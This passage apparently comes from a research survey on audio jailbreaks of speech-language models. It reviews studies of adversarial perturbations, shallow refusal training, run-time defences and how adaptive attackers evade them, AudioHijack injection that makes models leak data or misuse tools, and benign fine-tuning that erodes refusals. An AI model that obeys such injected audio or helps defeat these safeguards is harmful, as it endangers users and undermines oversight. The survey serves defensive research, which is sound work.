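Suppose the encoder has two inputs and two outputs, and it multiplies the first input by ten and leaves the second unchanged. Let $v$ be $(1, 1)$ before tuning and $(1, -1)$ after. These vectors are at right angles, so the later parts of the model now respond quite differently. But the gradients at the waveform are $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, which are almost parallel. The old perturbation would do 9/11 (82%) as much damage as a new one.

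If tuning had instead changed $v$ to $(-1, 1)$, the old perturbation would lower the loss rather than raise it. So the encoder strongly influences which disturbances become large, but the rest of the model determines how they affect the loss.

Existing experiments suggest that a shared encoder is neither sufficient nor necessary for old attack audio to keep working. The four models in *SpeechGuard* shared a frozen encoder, yet jailbreak audio made on one usually failed on the others. In the recogniser experiments, fine-tuning apparently updated the encoders too, yet the old audio kept most of its effect.

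A cleaner test would safety-tune two copies of one speech-language model on the same data, with the encoder frozen in one copy and trainable in the other. If freezing the encoder helps attacks keep working, more of the attack recordings made before tuning should work on the frozen-encoder copy. Researchers could then put the original encoder back into the other copy to see whether the failed recordings start working again. They would also need to test that copy on clean speech, because the swap itself might disrupt the model.

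### Which parts of an audio jailbreak matter?

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this question in Qwen2-Audio in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*. They used AdvWave-P, a version of AdvWave that adds a perturbation across the whole recording instead of appending extra sound. With white-box access, they computed a separate perturbation for each of 520 harmful requests spoken in a synthetic voice. A judge model classed 0.8% of the answers to clean audio as harmful, compared with 76.7% under attack. Correcting for the judge's mistakes on a hand-labelled sample raises the rate under attack to about 87%.

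The researchers then split each perturbation into eight frequency bands and removed one band at a time, leaving the speech itself unchanged. Removing the top band, from 5.6 to 8 kHz, cut the success rate to 5%. Removing a band around 1 kHz had the smallest effect, but still cut the rate to 29%.

The top band may have mattered most because it held the most energy, rather than because the jailbreak depends mainly on high frequencies. A band's share of the energy predicted its rank almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When Chen and colleagues redrew the bands to contain equal energy, removing any one of them left a success rate between 7% and 16%. A finer split pointed to a narrow band just below 8 kHz, but they had no matched control and left that result unresolved.

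Loss of energy alone doesn't explain why the attacks failed. Turning down the whole perturbation to match the energy lost with each band left the success rate near 75% or above, although this changed the waveform less than removing a band did. Another control removed the same amount of energy from frequency components scattered across the perturbation. At low frequencies, this weakened the attack less than removing a continuous band did.

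A finished perturbation seems to need most of its bands. When only one band was kept, the attack succeeded on at most 2% of requests. On a subset of 50 requests, adding the bands back from least to most important gave a success rate of 28% with seven bands and 80% with all eight.

An attacker who starts again has more freedom. In a small pilot with 20 requests, fresh perturbations confined to a random selection of about half the frequency components succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% when the attack could use all of them. A defence could therefore break nearly every old recording by disrupting part of its perturbation, while leaving plenty of room for new ones. (Chen and colleagues removed parts of the perturbation alone. A real filter would have to work on the mixture of perturbation and speech, so these are not results for a defence.)

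### Following the attack through the layers

The same study measured how far each removal shifted the language model's internal representation of the audio. Removals that caused a larger shift were more likely to break the jailbreak, even after the researchers allowed for the band's energy and for differences between requests. This association was stronger in later layers, with its coefficient rising from 0.63 at the adapter's output to 0.93 at layer 30 of 32 (95% confidence interval for the increase, 0.11 to 0.51).

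If the association is causal, the language model may build on the disturbance it receives from the encoder. Tuning the language model could then weaken an old attack even with the encoder frozen. But Chen and colleagues claim only an association, and their attempt to find a causal layer was inconclusive.

In one experiment, a recording with one band of the perturbation removed was run through the model, and the audio's representation at a chosen layer was replaced with the one from the full attack. This restored the jailbreak in 10 of 12 cases at the adapter's output and in none from layer 18 onwards. The success at the adapter's output is unsurprising because all the information from the audio passes through that point. The later failures are hard to interpret because the rest of the sequence had already taken in information from the weakened audio in earlier layers.

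Chen and colleagues found that an attack's success rate on Qwen2-Audio can fall even without fine-tuning. Attacks at half and double the usual size limit succeeded on 84% and 76% of 50 requests during optimisation, but on only 32% and 40% when the team restarted the same model and tested them again. The cause is unknown. A study that compared success during optimisation with success in a replay on the tuned model could therefore credit safety training with a drop that would have happened anyway. Researchers should first replay every recording on the unchanged base model. Because Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune the model, their audit can't show which features of an attack survive tuning.

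### Refusals decided in the first few words

The remaining explanation is that safety training may mainly change the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found this in text models from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared tuned and base models token by token along a harmful answer, and the two differed most at the beginning and much less later on.

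The opening words of a reply can strongly affect whether the rest is harmful. In one experiment, the Llama-2 base model, which had no safety tuning, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. A developer can therefore make a model look much safer by teaching it little more than to begin its replies with a refusal.

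The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$P(h\mid x)=P(h_{\text{start}}\mid x)\times P(h_{\text{rest}}\mid x,h_{\text{start}}).$$

Suppose safety training lowers the probability of the harmful start from 90% to 0.1% but leaves the probability of the rest, given that start, at 90%. Without an attack, the full harmful answer now has a probability of about 0.1%. An attack that restores the probability of the start to 90% raises the probability of the full answer to 81%, the same as before training.

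Qi and colleagues tested this weakness by writing the beginning of a harmful answer for the safety-tuned Llama-2 model and letting it continue. With five tokens supplied, the model gave harmful answers to 42.1% of requests, and with 40 tokens the rate rose to 57.0%. An attacker who controls only the audio can't write the start of the reply, but can exploit the same weakness by computing audio meant to make the model begin by agreeing.

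The best evidence that depth matters comes from an experiment by Qi and colleagues that made refusals deeper. They trained the model further on 256 examples, many of which began with a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal, and mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. Afterwards, a five-token harmful opening worked on only 2.8% of requests. The training also weakened an attack that computes a text suffix, but did not stop it completely. That attack's success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another.

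These models are old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current text models as concentrated in the first few tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), however, found that a model partway through a harmful answer still had the information it needed to refuse. When the study inserted the marker that opens an assistant's turn at that point, the model's internal activations clearly separated harmful from harmless content, and the separation was better further into the answer.

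The opening of a model's reply to audio input doesn't always determine whether the rest is safe. The Rebellion model's replies often began by agreeing but then became safe, while some replies in *SpeechGuard* began safely and turned harmful.

To test whether an attack on a speech-language model works mainly by controlling how the reply begins, researchers could play the model an unperturbed harmful request and force an agreeable opening. If the model then gave harmful answers about as often as under a new white-box attack, control of the opening would explain most of that attack's success. Researchers could also train a copy of the model on refusals that begin partway through an answer, with the encoder frozen and no perturbed audio. If new attacks on the copy produced just as many agreeable openings but fewer harmful answers, neither the encoder nor a change in sensitivity at the start of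 the reply could explain the drop.

### Why jailbreak recordings may transfer less well

Shallow refusals make fresh attacks easier, but they don't guarantee that an old recording will work. They might make it fail, because safety training changes the probabilities of the opening words that the recording was built to control.

Suppose a model's refusal margin on a clean harmful request is 2, and a perturbation lowers it by 3. The margin under attack is −1, so the model is more likely to agree than to refuse. Safety training then raises the clean margin to 6. If the same perturbation still lowers it by 3, the margin under attack is 3, and the odds of refusal are about 20 to 1. The perturbation now rarely succeeds, even though its effect on the margin hasn't changed. A new attack needs to lower the margin by only a little more than 6 to make the model more likely to agree than to refuse.

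Attacks that only cause transcription errors don't face this threshold, because each wrong word adds to the error rate. They also depend less on the direction of the perturbation's effect. In the encoder example, changing $v$ to $(-1, 1)$ reversed the effect of the old perturbation. A reversal like that could make a jailbreak push the model towards refusal instead of agreement, whereas a recogniser might make mistakes either way.

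Attacks that push a model well past the point of error also tend to transfer better than those that barely cross it, according to Demontis and colleagues. The *SpeechGuard* attacks barely crossed it. This probably explains some of the gap between their low transfer rates and the high rates for recognisers, though no experiment has separated this effect from the other differences.

Researchers could check this reasoning by measuring how far each old recording moves the refusal margin before and after tuning, and whether the final answer is harmful.

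## Do run-time defences hold once the attacker knows about them?

Run-time defences usually get weaker once the attacker knows about them. On one speech-language model, adding noise to every recording cut the success rate of a white-box attack from 91% to 2.5%, but the rate rose to 68% when the attacker planned for the noise. A detector that caught 93% of recordings with hidden instructions caught only 69% after a small change to the attack. Many other run-time defences keep attack success rates low only against old attack recordings or attacks that involve no computed perturbation.

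A run-time defence acts on each request without changing the model's weights. It may alter the audio, adjust the model's internal activations, add a warning to the prompt, or block requests that look dangerous. Developers can add such a defence to a model they didn't train, and it usually takes far less computing than adversarial training.

### Adding noise

In the simplest of these defences, from *SpeechGuard*, Peri and colleagues added white noise to every recording before it reached the audio encoder. They expected the noise to drown out the perturbation while leaving the speech clear enough for the encoder to process. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded at each noise level, measured in decibels below the speech.

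| Model | No noise | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB (loudest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, no transcription stage | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flan-T5 with transcription stage | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Mistral | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Mistral with extra safety tuning | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Noise at 60 dB worked surprisingly well, given that it is only slightly louder than the perturbations. Under the straight-line approximation in the previous section, random noise this quiet shouldn't undo a perturbation whose effects all add up. The perturbations may have relied on fine details of how the model responds to one exact waveform, or they may have only just succeeded. The second explanation fits Peri and colleagues' attack, which stopped at the first harmful answer. An attack that continued past that point might have survived the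 same noise.

These perturbations were also fitted to the undefended model, so the table shows old audio tested against a new defence. Peri and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack on the Flan-T5 model with the transcription stage, using noise at 24 dB. The attack took larger steps and succeeded on 68.2% of clips, compared with 2.5% for the old audio at the same noise level.

The attacker needed louder perturbations to do this. They averaged 10 dB below the speech instead of 60 dB below, which is 100,000 times the energy and about 25 times the energy of the defensive noise. A listener would probably notice that in a tampered voicemail, but it wouldn't matter to someone jailbreaking their own assistant.

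An attacker could probably do better than the 68.2%. The attack had succeeded on about 60% of clips after 50 steps and ended after 100, and Peri and colleagues accept that a larger budget could raise the rate. They also do not mention averaging the gradient over many draws of the noise, which is how Athalye and colleagues broke image defences that relied on randomness. The defence is a cut-down version of randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Because the defence uses only one noisy copy, it lacks the mathematical guarantee that voting makes possible.

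Noise also made the models less useful. On 100 harmless questions, the Mistral model with extra safety tuning gave 81 helpful answers without noise, 73 with noise at 60 dB and 69 with louder noise at 30 dB. The Flan-T5 model from the adaptive test gave 42, 35 and 30, losing more than a quarter of its helpful answers at 30 dB. Peri and colleagues did not measure helpfulness at 24 dB, the level they used against the adaptive attack, so it is unknown how much helpfulness the models lose under the defence that limited the attack's success rate to 68.2%.

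Other attacks are less fragile. *I am bad* (2025), a study of universal audio jailbreaks, found that degrading the audio did not reliably weaken them. A defence that relies on one kind of perturbation being fragile may therefore not work against perturbations designed to work on many recordings.

### Replacing the disturbed activations

Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, tried to repair the model's internal activations instead of the audio. Their fresh white-box attack on undefended Qwen2-Audio succeeded on 79.5% of 246 harmful questions, averaged over three synthetic voices. The model had refused every question without the attack.

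The defence starts by looking for the neurons that the perturbation disturbs most. For each neuron $i$, Djanibekov and colleagues compared its activation $A_i$ on the clean recording $x$ with its activation on the attacked one, averaged over the $L$ positions in the sequence:

$$\Delta A_i=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\big|A_i(x_n+\delta_n)-A_i(x_n)\big| .$$

They ranked the neurons by this difference and chose a share from the top, between 0.1% and 20%. They then tried replacing those neurons' activations with the values from the clean recording (activation patching), setting the activations to zero, or adding a constant to them. Patching worked best and stopped up to 99% of the attacks.

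The next table shows how some of these changes affected Qwen2-Audio's answers to harmless audio. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 10 for usefulness.

| Defence on Qwen2-Audio | Word error rate, clean read speech | Usefulness of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 6.77 |
| Denoiser alone | 3.4% | 6.28 |
| White noise, quietest setting | 7.3% | 5.96 |
| White noise, loudest setting | 27.9% | 5.25 |
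| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 2.9% | 6.41 |
| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 3.2% | 6.80 |
| Adding a constant to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 85.9% | 5.97 |

Djanibekov and colleagues measured the safety and usefulness of patching the language model on two different versions of the defence. In the safety tests, they patched in activations from the original clean recording, which a deployed system never has because the attacker sends only the altered one. In the usefulness tests, where patching seemed to do little harm, they used a denoiser to estimate the clean recording, as a real system would have to.

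The clean recording makes the safety test much easier, because Qwen2-Audio already refused every clean request and patching restores some of its activations from that request. Replacing 5% of the language model's neurons was enough, which suggests that the jailbreak depends on a fairly small part of the network. But this doesn't show that the defence would work with estimated activations.

Djanibekov and colleagues also made their attack recordings on the undefended model, then replayed them with the defence switched on. Their attacker could compute gradients through the target model, which they argue made it unnecessary to test weaker attackers, but it never computed gradients through the defence. An adaptive attacker would look for audio that still causes a jailbreak after denoising and patching.

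The denoiser alone stopped 99.2% of the same recordings, so patching could improve safety very little beyond that. Patching's advantage was that it kept the model useful. The success of such a simple denoiser is another sign that perturbations fitted to an undefended model are easy to disrupt.

In the last row of the table, adding a constant to a few encoder neurons achieved a high defence rate but left the model unable to transcribe most words. The team judged safety by matching phrases in the answers, which can count an irrelevant or meaningless answer as safe. They recognised this problem and therefore measured usefulness separately. They also note that the defence triples the computation needed to run the model, not counting the denoiser.

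### Steering the model towards refusal

Activation steering adds a fixed vector $v$ to the model's internal state $h$ at each generated token:

$$h'=h+\alpha v .$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. In text models, researchers often compute $v$ as the average difference between the states for harmful and harmless requests. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with spoken requests on Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, another speech-language model. Harmful answers became more common than with no defence.

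They explain the failure by comparing how Qwen2-Audio represents text and speech. Harmful and harmless written questions overlap in the early layers and separate in the middle ones, while spoken questions are apart from the start. Lin and colleagues conclude that the difference between harmful and harmless speech doesn't give a usable direction for refusal. (The evidence is a two-dimensional map of the activations, and such maps can distort distances.)

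SARSteer therefore takes its refusal direction from written refusals. It then finds the main directions in which the model's states vary on harmless requests and removes them from the refusal direction. This is meant to push harmful requests towards refusal while leaving harmless ones mostly unaffected.

Liao and colleagues provide some support for intervening at this stage. They examined audio jailbreaks layer by layer and found that the middle layers still contained information about the risk of the request, but the later layers failed to turn it into a refusal. Their defence, described earlier, uses the middle layers to decide when to steer the later ones.

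The steering vector is a constant, so an attacker with the weights can add it too and compute gradients for PGD through the steered model as easily as through the original. If steering raises the refusal margin by 3, the attacker has to find a perturbation that lowers it by about 3 more. A larger $\alpha$ makes this harder but also risks more refusals of harmless requests. Measuring how well steering protects against a white-box attacker requires computing the attack with steering switched on and recording how much louder or slower it has to become.

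### Adding a signal that triggers refusal

In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) computed a universal perturbation that makes the model refuse jailbreaks, then added it to every request. They suppose that a safety-trained model contains "shortcuts" to refusal that the right input can trigger, much as an adversarial perturbation triggers compliance.

Encoders taken from Whisper read a Mel-spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. ALMGuard's signal is a change $\delta$ to this grid. Jin and colleagues found it with PGD by solving

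$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(M(a(x))+m\odot\delta),\,y_{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|m\odot\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon .$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $a$ is one of several jailbreak methods applied to it, and $M$ converts the result into a Mel-spectrogram. The target $y_{\text{safe}}$ is the same refusal for every request. The binary mask $m$ confines the signal to certain frequency bands.

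The mask is there because the signal could make ordinary speech harder to understand. Jin and colleagues first tried adding a penalty for transcription errors to the objective, but this did little to protect the model's usefulness. They then scored each band $f$ by

$$s_f=\frac{g_f^{\text{safe}}}{g_f^{\text{speech}}+\varepsilon},$$

where $g_f^{\text{safe}}$ is the average size of the refusal loss's gradient in that band, $g_f^{\text{speech}}$ is the same for the transcription loss, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high score means that changing the band affects refusals a lot and transcription only a little. The signal uses only the highest-scoring bands.

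Across four models, ALMGuard cut the average success rate of recent audio jailbreaks to 4.6%. On Qwen2-Audio, AdvWave succeeded 3.1% of the time and the attack from *I am bad* succeeded 0.5% of the time. Jin and colleagues report no noticeable loss of usefulness on two benchmarks and almost no added delay, since adding a ready-made signal takes very little computation.

They also prove a bound on how well the signal should work on new jailbreaks. If $\widehat{R}$ is the average refusal loss on $n$ training jailbreaks and $R$ is the average on jailbreaks in the real world, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

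$$R\le\widehat{R}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance that the bound fails, and the proof scales the loss to lie between 0 and 1. With 1,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the extra term is about 0.04. But the theorem assumes that the training jailbreaks are a random sample of the ones the model will meet, and that the signal was fixed without looking at them. Jin and colleagues broke the second assumption by choosing the signal because it worked on those examples. An adaptive attacker would also break the first, by choosing new audio after learning the signal, so the bound does not cover adaptive attacks.

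Jin and colleagues report that ALMGuard is strongly robust to adaptive attacks, a result most run-time defences lack. An independent attempt to break it would still be very useful, because the text defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their developers' own tests. ALMGuard also uses the same signal for every request, so an attacker who has the signal can include it in every step of PGD and attack the defended system like any other model.

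A company might try to keep the signal secret, since it is easier to replace than a model's weights. But an attacker with an open model could compute a similar signal and develop attacks against it. How well these attacks would work against the secret one depends on how much two signals for the same model differ.

### Filters and warnings

Input filters and safety prompts are the easiest run-time defences to add. In the ten-model comparison described earlier, Feng and colleagues found that five attacks succeeded on average 24.5% of the time with no defence, 16.5% with the VoiceShield filter and 6.4% with a written warning in the prompt. The filter raised the refusal rate for benign requests from 17.1% to 30.7%, and the warning raised it to 46.1%.

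Per 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the filter prevented 8 harmful answers and caused about 14 more refusals of harmless requests. The warning prevented 18 and caused 29. The two defences therefore caused roughly the same number of extra refusals for each harmful answer prevented, and the warning mostly increased both effects. On a service where nearly all requests are harmless, the extra refusals would far outnumber the jailbreaks prevented.

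The filter worked best when the harmful request was stated openly. It cut the success rate of persuasive stories from 37.6% to 16.2%, but that of harmful requests hidden among harmless material only from 16.5% to 15.2%. For ordinary audio effects such as echo and changes of speed, the filter cut the success rate from 22.3% to 18.9%, and the warning cut it to 2.2%.

Two of the attacks tried up to 20 versions of each request against the defended model and counted as successful if any version worked. This is harder to defend against than a single replay because the attacker can see which versions pass. But the attacker sampled the versions rather than learning from earlier failures. The search was also slow, taking about 75 seconds per request to try 20 voices, compared with 12 seconds to rewrite the request as a story and speak it. The filter checks a request in 0.14 seconds, so it adds little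 delay even when it only slows an attacker down.

None of these attacks used gradients, and Feng and colleagues say they did not test adaptive white-box attacks. VoiceShield is a classifier built on Whisper, so an attacker with a copy could search for one perturbation that gets past both VoiceShield and the model it protects. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) tested optimised adversarial audio against two safety prompts, a text-safety classifier from Meta and several kinds of audio processing. It concluded that more effective defences designed for audio jailbreaks are needed.

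Warning prompts can make a model refuse more harmless questions, and a developer who tests only ordinary questions can miss this. Lin and colleagues paired each harmful spoken question with a similarly worded harmless one. For example, they paired a question about faking a bank statement with one about getting an official copy. Undefended Qwen2-Audio refused 62.0% of the harmful questions and 21.6% of the harmless ones. One warning prompt raised these figures to 75.6% and 36.0%, and another to 90.0% and 63.6%. On a general audio benchmark, however, neither warning raised the refusal rate above 3%.

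### Audio that gives its own instructions

All the defences described so far deal with a user who wants a harmful answer. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies audio that a third party has tampered with before an honest user plays it to an assistant. The attack, AudioHijack, makes the model follow the attacker's instructions whatever the user asks. It can make the model claim to hear nothing, give out a phishing link or use a tool without permission. The perturbation sounds like natural room echo.

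With white-box access to 13 open models, AudioHijack had average success rates of 79% to 96% on unseen user instructions, depending on the type of misbehaviour. One of several defences the team then tried was a prompt that explained the attack and gave examples of normal and hijacked replies. It cut success by less than 7 percentage points for most types of misbehaviour. The prompt therefore failed the easiest of the four tests, in which the audio is made for the undefended model.

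Asking the model to check its own answer worked little better. The check caught 28% of all attacks, successful or not, and wrongly flagged 4% of clean recordings. It almost never caught attacks that made the model refuse a normal request, perhaps because a polite refusal looks like proper behaviour.

The next defence hid parts of the audio from the model and measured how much its predictions changed. This separated attacked from clean recordings only moderately well. At the threshold where misses and false alarms were equally common, both rates were between 21% and 36%, depending on how much audio was hidden. Filtering, resampling and similar distortions did only slightly better than guessing. The team thinks these distortions fail to remove a perturbation shaped like echo. By contrast, faint hiss defeated the *SpeechGuard* perturbations.

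The best detector looked at attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. AudioHijack works partly by drawing attention away from the user's instruction and towards the audio. For each answer, the detector computes

$$D=W_{\text{audio}}-W_{\text{user}},$$

where $W_{\text{audio}}$ and $W_{\text{user}}$ list the attention that the answer pays to the audio and to the user's instruction across the whole model. A simple classifier trained on these differences caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

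The team then tested an attacker who knew about the detector. The attacker weakened the part of the attack that shifts attention, which lowered its success rate by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector now caught 69% of attacks, and 90% of its alarms were correct. If the original attack works 90% of the time, the weakened one works 80%, and detection doesn't depend on whether an attack works, the share of attacks that both work and go unnoticed would rise from about 6% to about 25%.

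Even that may overstate the detector's robustness, because the attacker only turned down an existing part of the attack and did not search directly for audio that the classifier would label as clean. The defender could retrain the classifier on the weaker attacks, but a fair test would then let the attacker adapt again.

False alarms also matter more in use than in the test, because attacks are probably rarer. If half the recordings in the test were attacked, the original figures imply false alarms on about 2% of clean recordings. A service that receives 100,000 recordings, 100 of them attacked, would catch 93 attacks and raise about 1,900 false alarms. The service could reasonably respond to an alarm by asking the user to confirm the action, but blocking every flagged recording would annoy many people.

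### Attacks on commercial systems

Chen, Wang and their team also replayed audio made on open models to three commercial voice agents. For each type of misbehaviour, they chose 50 recordings that had worked on the open model, so the success rates roughly measure how much of the effect carried over. Audio made on the open version of Phi-4-Multimodal succeeded 53% to 98% of the time on Microsoft's hosted version, and audio made on Voxtral-Mini succeeded 52% to 97% of the time on Mistral's hosted version. The attackers did not know how the hosted systems formatted their instructions for using tools.

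The same Voxtral-Mini audio also worked on the larger Voxtral-Small, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. Success ranged from 14% for phishing links, which have to be exact, to 65% for making the model refuse a request. Most of these rates are well above the 11.9% and 19.5% that Peri and colleagues found when they replayed audio between their two Mistral models. AudioHijack trains each recording to work with many user instructions, which may also help it work on a different language model.

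An application can limit the damage even when the model follows the attacker's instructions in the audio. In one test, AudioHijack made Voxtral-Mini look up calendar entries and email them to the attacker in 59% of attempts, compared with 89% to 96% for simpler tool misuse on the same model. The rate was lower largely because Voxtral-Mini often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. The model did this on its own, so a better attack might stop it from asking. If the application's code required confirmation, no perturbation of the audio could disable that check, and the attacker would also have to fool the user.

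## Can later fine-tuning undo the protection?

Later fine-tuning can undo a speech-language model's refusals, even when the new training data is harmless. In one experiment, training on ordinary factual questions raised the share of harmful spoken requests a model answered from about 5% to 87%. No published study appears to have tested whether such tuning also makes old adversarial audio work again. Tests on speech classifiers and image models suggest that an adversarially trained encoder keeps its protection while it stays frozen, but can lose it quickly once later training changes the encoder.

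### Harmless audio, harmful answers

Researchers already knew about this problem in text models. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks on Llama-2 and Mistral succeeded more often after fine-tuning on maths problems, film-review sentences or code. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that compliance with unsafe prompts rose up to four-fold in some settings, depending on the languages used for training and testing.

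*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, from April 2026, extended this work to the speech-language models Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. The researchers froze each audio encoder and tuned the language model with LoRA. Their main training set, SD-QA, has 6,083 factual questions read by native speakers from 11 English accent regions. They tested the tuned models on harmful requests spoken in a synthetic voice, 520 from AdvBench and 939 from SafetyBench.

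They suspected that some harmless recordings would do more damage than others, depending on how close they were to harmful ones. To measure this, they used an encoder $e$ to turn each harmless recording $b_i$ and each harmful request $h_j$ into a vector, then found the distance from $b_i$ to its nearest harmful neighbour:

$$d_i=\min_j\big[1-\cos\big(e(b_i),e(h_j)\big)\big].$$

They ranked the harmless recordings by $d_i$ and trained on the closest 25%, 50% or 75%. The encoder determines what "close" means. Sentence-BERT uses only the transcript, so it measures closeness in meaning. WavLM measures closeness in sound, and Whisper measures a mix of the two. The researchers also ranked the recordings with each model's own encoder.

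A person looking through the selected data would see nothing wrong with it. For example, a question about when the polio vaccine was developed was among the closest to a harmful request when measured with Whisper. The nearest harmful request was for help hacking into a company network.

The table gives the share of AdvBench requests that received harmful answers. The figures after tuning are for the closest quarter of SD-QA unless marked otherwise.

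| Model | Before tuning | Close in meaning | Close in sound | Close in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 87.12% | 34.62% | – |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 20.19% | no increase | 24.42% (closest half) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 9.42% | 23.46% | 30.09% |

The choice of data mattered as well as the tuning. Fine-tuning on a random quarter of the data raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate to only 5.19%, and using a random half lowered Kimi-Audio's to 2.88%. General damage to the models doesn't explain the increases, since accuracy on a reasoning test fell by at most about five percentage points in the versions the researchers checked.

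The 87% figure is an extreme case. The same tuned Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 26.3% of SafetyBench requests, up from 14.2% before tuning. Training on multiple-choice questions instead raised Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers on AdvBench to as much as 71%, but slightly lowered Audio Flamingo 3's rate and left Qwen2.5-Omni's below 2%. Training on examples with written-out reasoning changed the AdvBench rates of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni by less than one point. In one example, Qwen2.5-Omni began to comply with a request but corrected itself while reasoning.

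### Why the riskier data differs between models

The researchers attribute the differences to how each system processes sound before it reaches the language model. Kimi-Audio uses two encoders, one of which converts speech into a limited set of codes that keep the content but lose much of the speaker's voice. They think its refusals depend mainly on those codes, which would explain why data close in meaning did the most damage. Audio Flamingo 3 passes Whisper's output through a small network that compresses it and probably discards fine acoustic detail, so closeness in sound made little difference. Qwen2.5-Omni does not compress Whisper's output this way, and data close in sound was enough to weaken its refusals.

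This is plausible, but three models that differ in many other ways can't establish it. The amount of training data is another complication. When the researchers trained Audio Flamingo 3 on the closest three quarters of recordings by meaning instead of the closest quarter, its harmful-answer rate rose from 20.19% to 32.12%, although the added recordings were less close. That is also higher than the 24.42% rate after training on recordings selected for closeness in both meaning and sound, which the researchers consider the most dangerous kind for this model.

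The measure of closeness in sound may partly reflect how much a recording resembles synthetic speech, because one speech synthesiser produced all the harmful requests. Some harmless synthetic recordings had a distance of zero from harmful ones in Whisper's representation, even though their content was unrelated.

### Tuning on audio and on text

The researchers also tuned two of the models on transcripts of the same selected questions to test whether the audio itself mattered. With the quarter of questions closest in meaning, text tuning lowered Audio Flamingo 3's harmful-answer rate from 7.69% to 2.12%, while audio tuning raised it to 20.19%. On Qwen2.5-Omni, text tuning did more harm, raising the rate to 16.35%, compared with 9.42% after audio tuning.

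They attribute this to where audio and text fall in the language model's representation space. The models learned to refuse mostly from text. In Audio Flamingo 3, the representations of compressed audio seem to lie far from those of text, in a region where refusals are less secure, and training on audio weakens them. Qwen2.5-Omni represents audio and text more similarly, so fine-tuning on either disturbs the same refusals, and text does so more directly.

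The team also measured a refusal signal inside the models. At each layer, they subtracted the average state for answered requests from the average for refused ones, then measured how far the tuned model's states pointed in that direction. In a late layer of Audio Flamingo 3, the signal fell from about 186 to 34 after audio tuning on the closest quarter, and to 8 after audio tuning on the closest three quarters. It stayed near its original strength after text tuning on the closest quarter.

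The evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is weaker. The original model answered only one of the 520 requests, so the average for answered requests is based on a single example. The signal also ended slightly higher after text tuning (42) than after audio tuning (37), even though text tuning produced more harmful answers.

The researchers conclude that the tuned models still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. The effect of a safety prompt supports this better than the frozen encoders do. The encoders process each request exactly as before, but that doesn't show what the language model recognises.

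### Two remedies

One remedy is to train on the harmless recordings farthest from harmful ones. This worked for Audio Flamingo 3 in every condition, leaving AdvBench rates between 1.4% and 6.0% and also lowering SafetyBench rates. For Kimi-Audio, training on recordings distant in meaning lowered the AdvBench rate to between 0.2% and 3.3%, but training on the half most distant in sound raised it to 21.5%.

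The remedy failed in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen2.5-Omni. AdvBench rates rose from 0.19% to between 1.7% and 10.8%, and SafetyBench rates rose from 3.4% to as much as 21.3%. The researchers suspect that almost any tuning makes a model less safe when it gives so few harmful answers to begin with.

It is also unclear how stable these results are. Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to 32.12% of AdvBench requests after training on the closest three quarters of a dataset by meaning, but to 2.31% after training on the farthest three quarters, even though the two subsets share two thirds of their recordings. Either the recordings they don't share have a very large influence, or the outcome varies a lot between training runs. Repeating each run with different random seeds would help show which explanation is right.

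The second remedy is a short prompt at run time that tells the tuned model to refuse harmful requests. It worked much more consistently.

| Model | AdvBench: original | Tuned | Tuned, with prompt | SafetyBench: original | Tuned | Tuned, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6% | 65.6% | 0.0% | 14.2% | 17.8% | 0.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 24.4% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 21.4% | 5.9% |
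| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 30.1% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 24.9% | 5.9% |

The models could probably still recognise harmful requests, since one paragraph of instructions restored so many refusals. But the test left out more vulnerable versions of two models, the Kimi-Audio version with the 87% rate and the Audio Flamingo 3 version with the 32% rate, although the researchers describe the versions they tested as each model's most vulnerable. The test also didn't measure how many harmless requests the prompted models refused, and safety prompts usually make models refuse more of them.

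### Refusals without an attack

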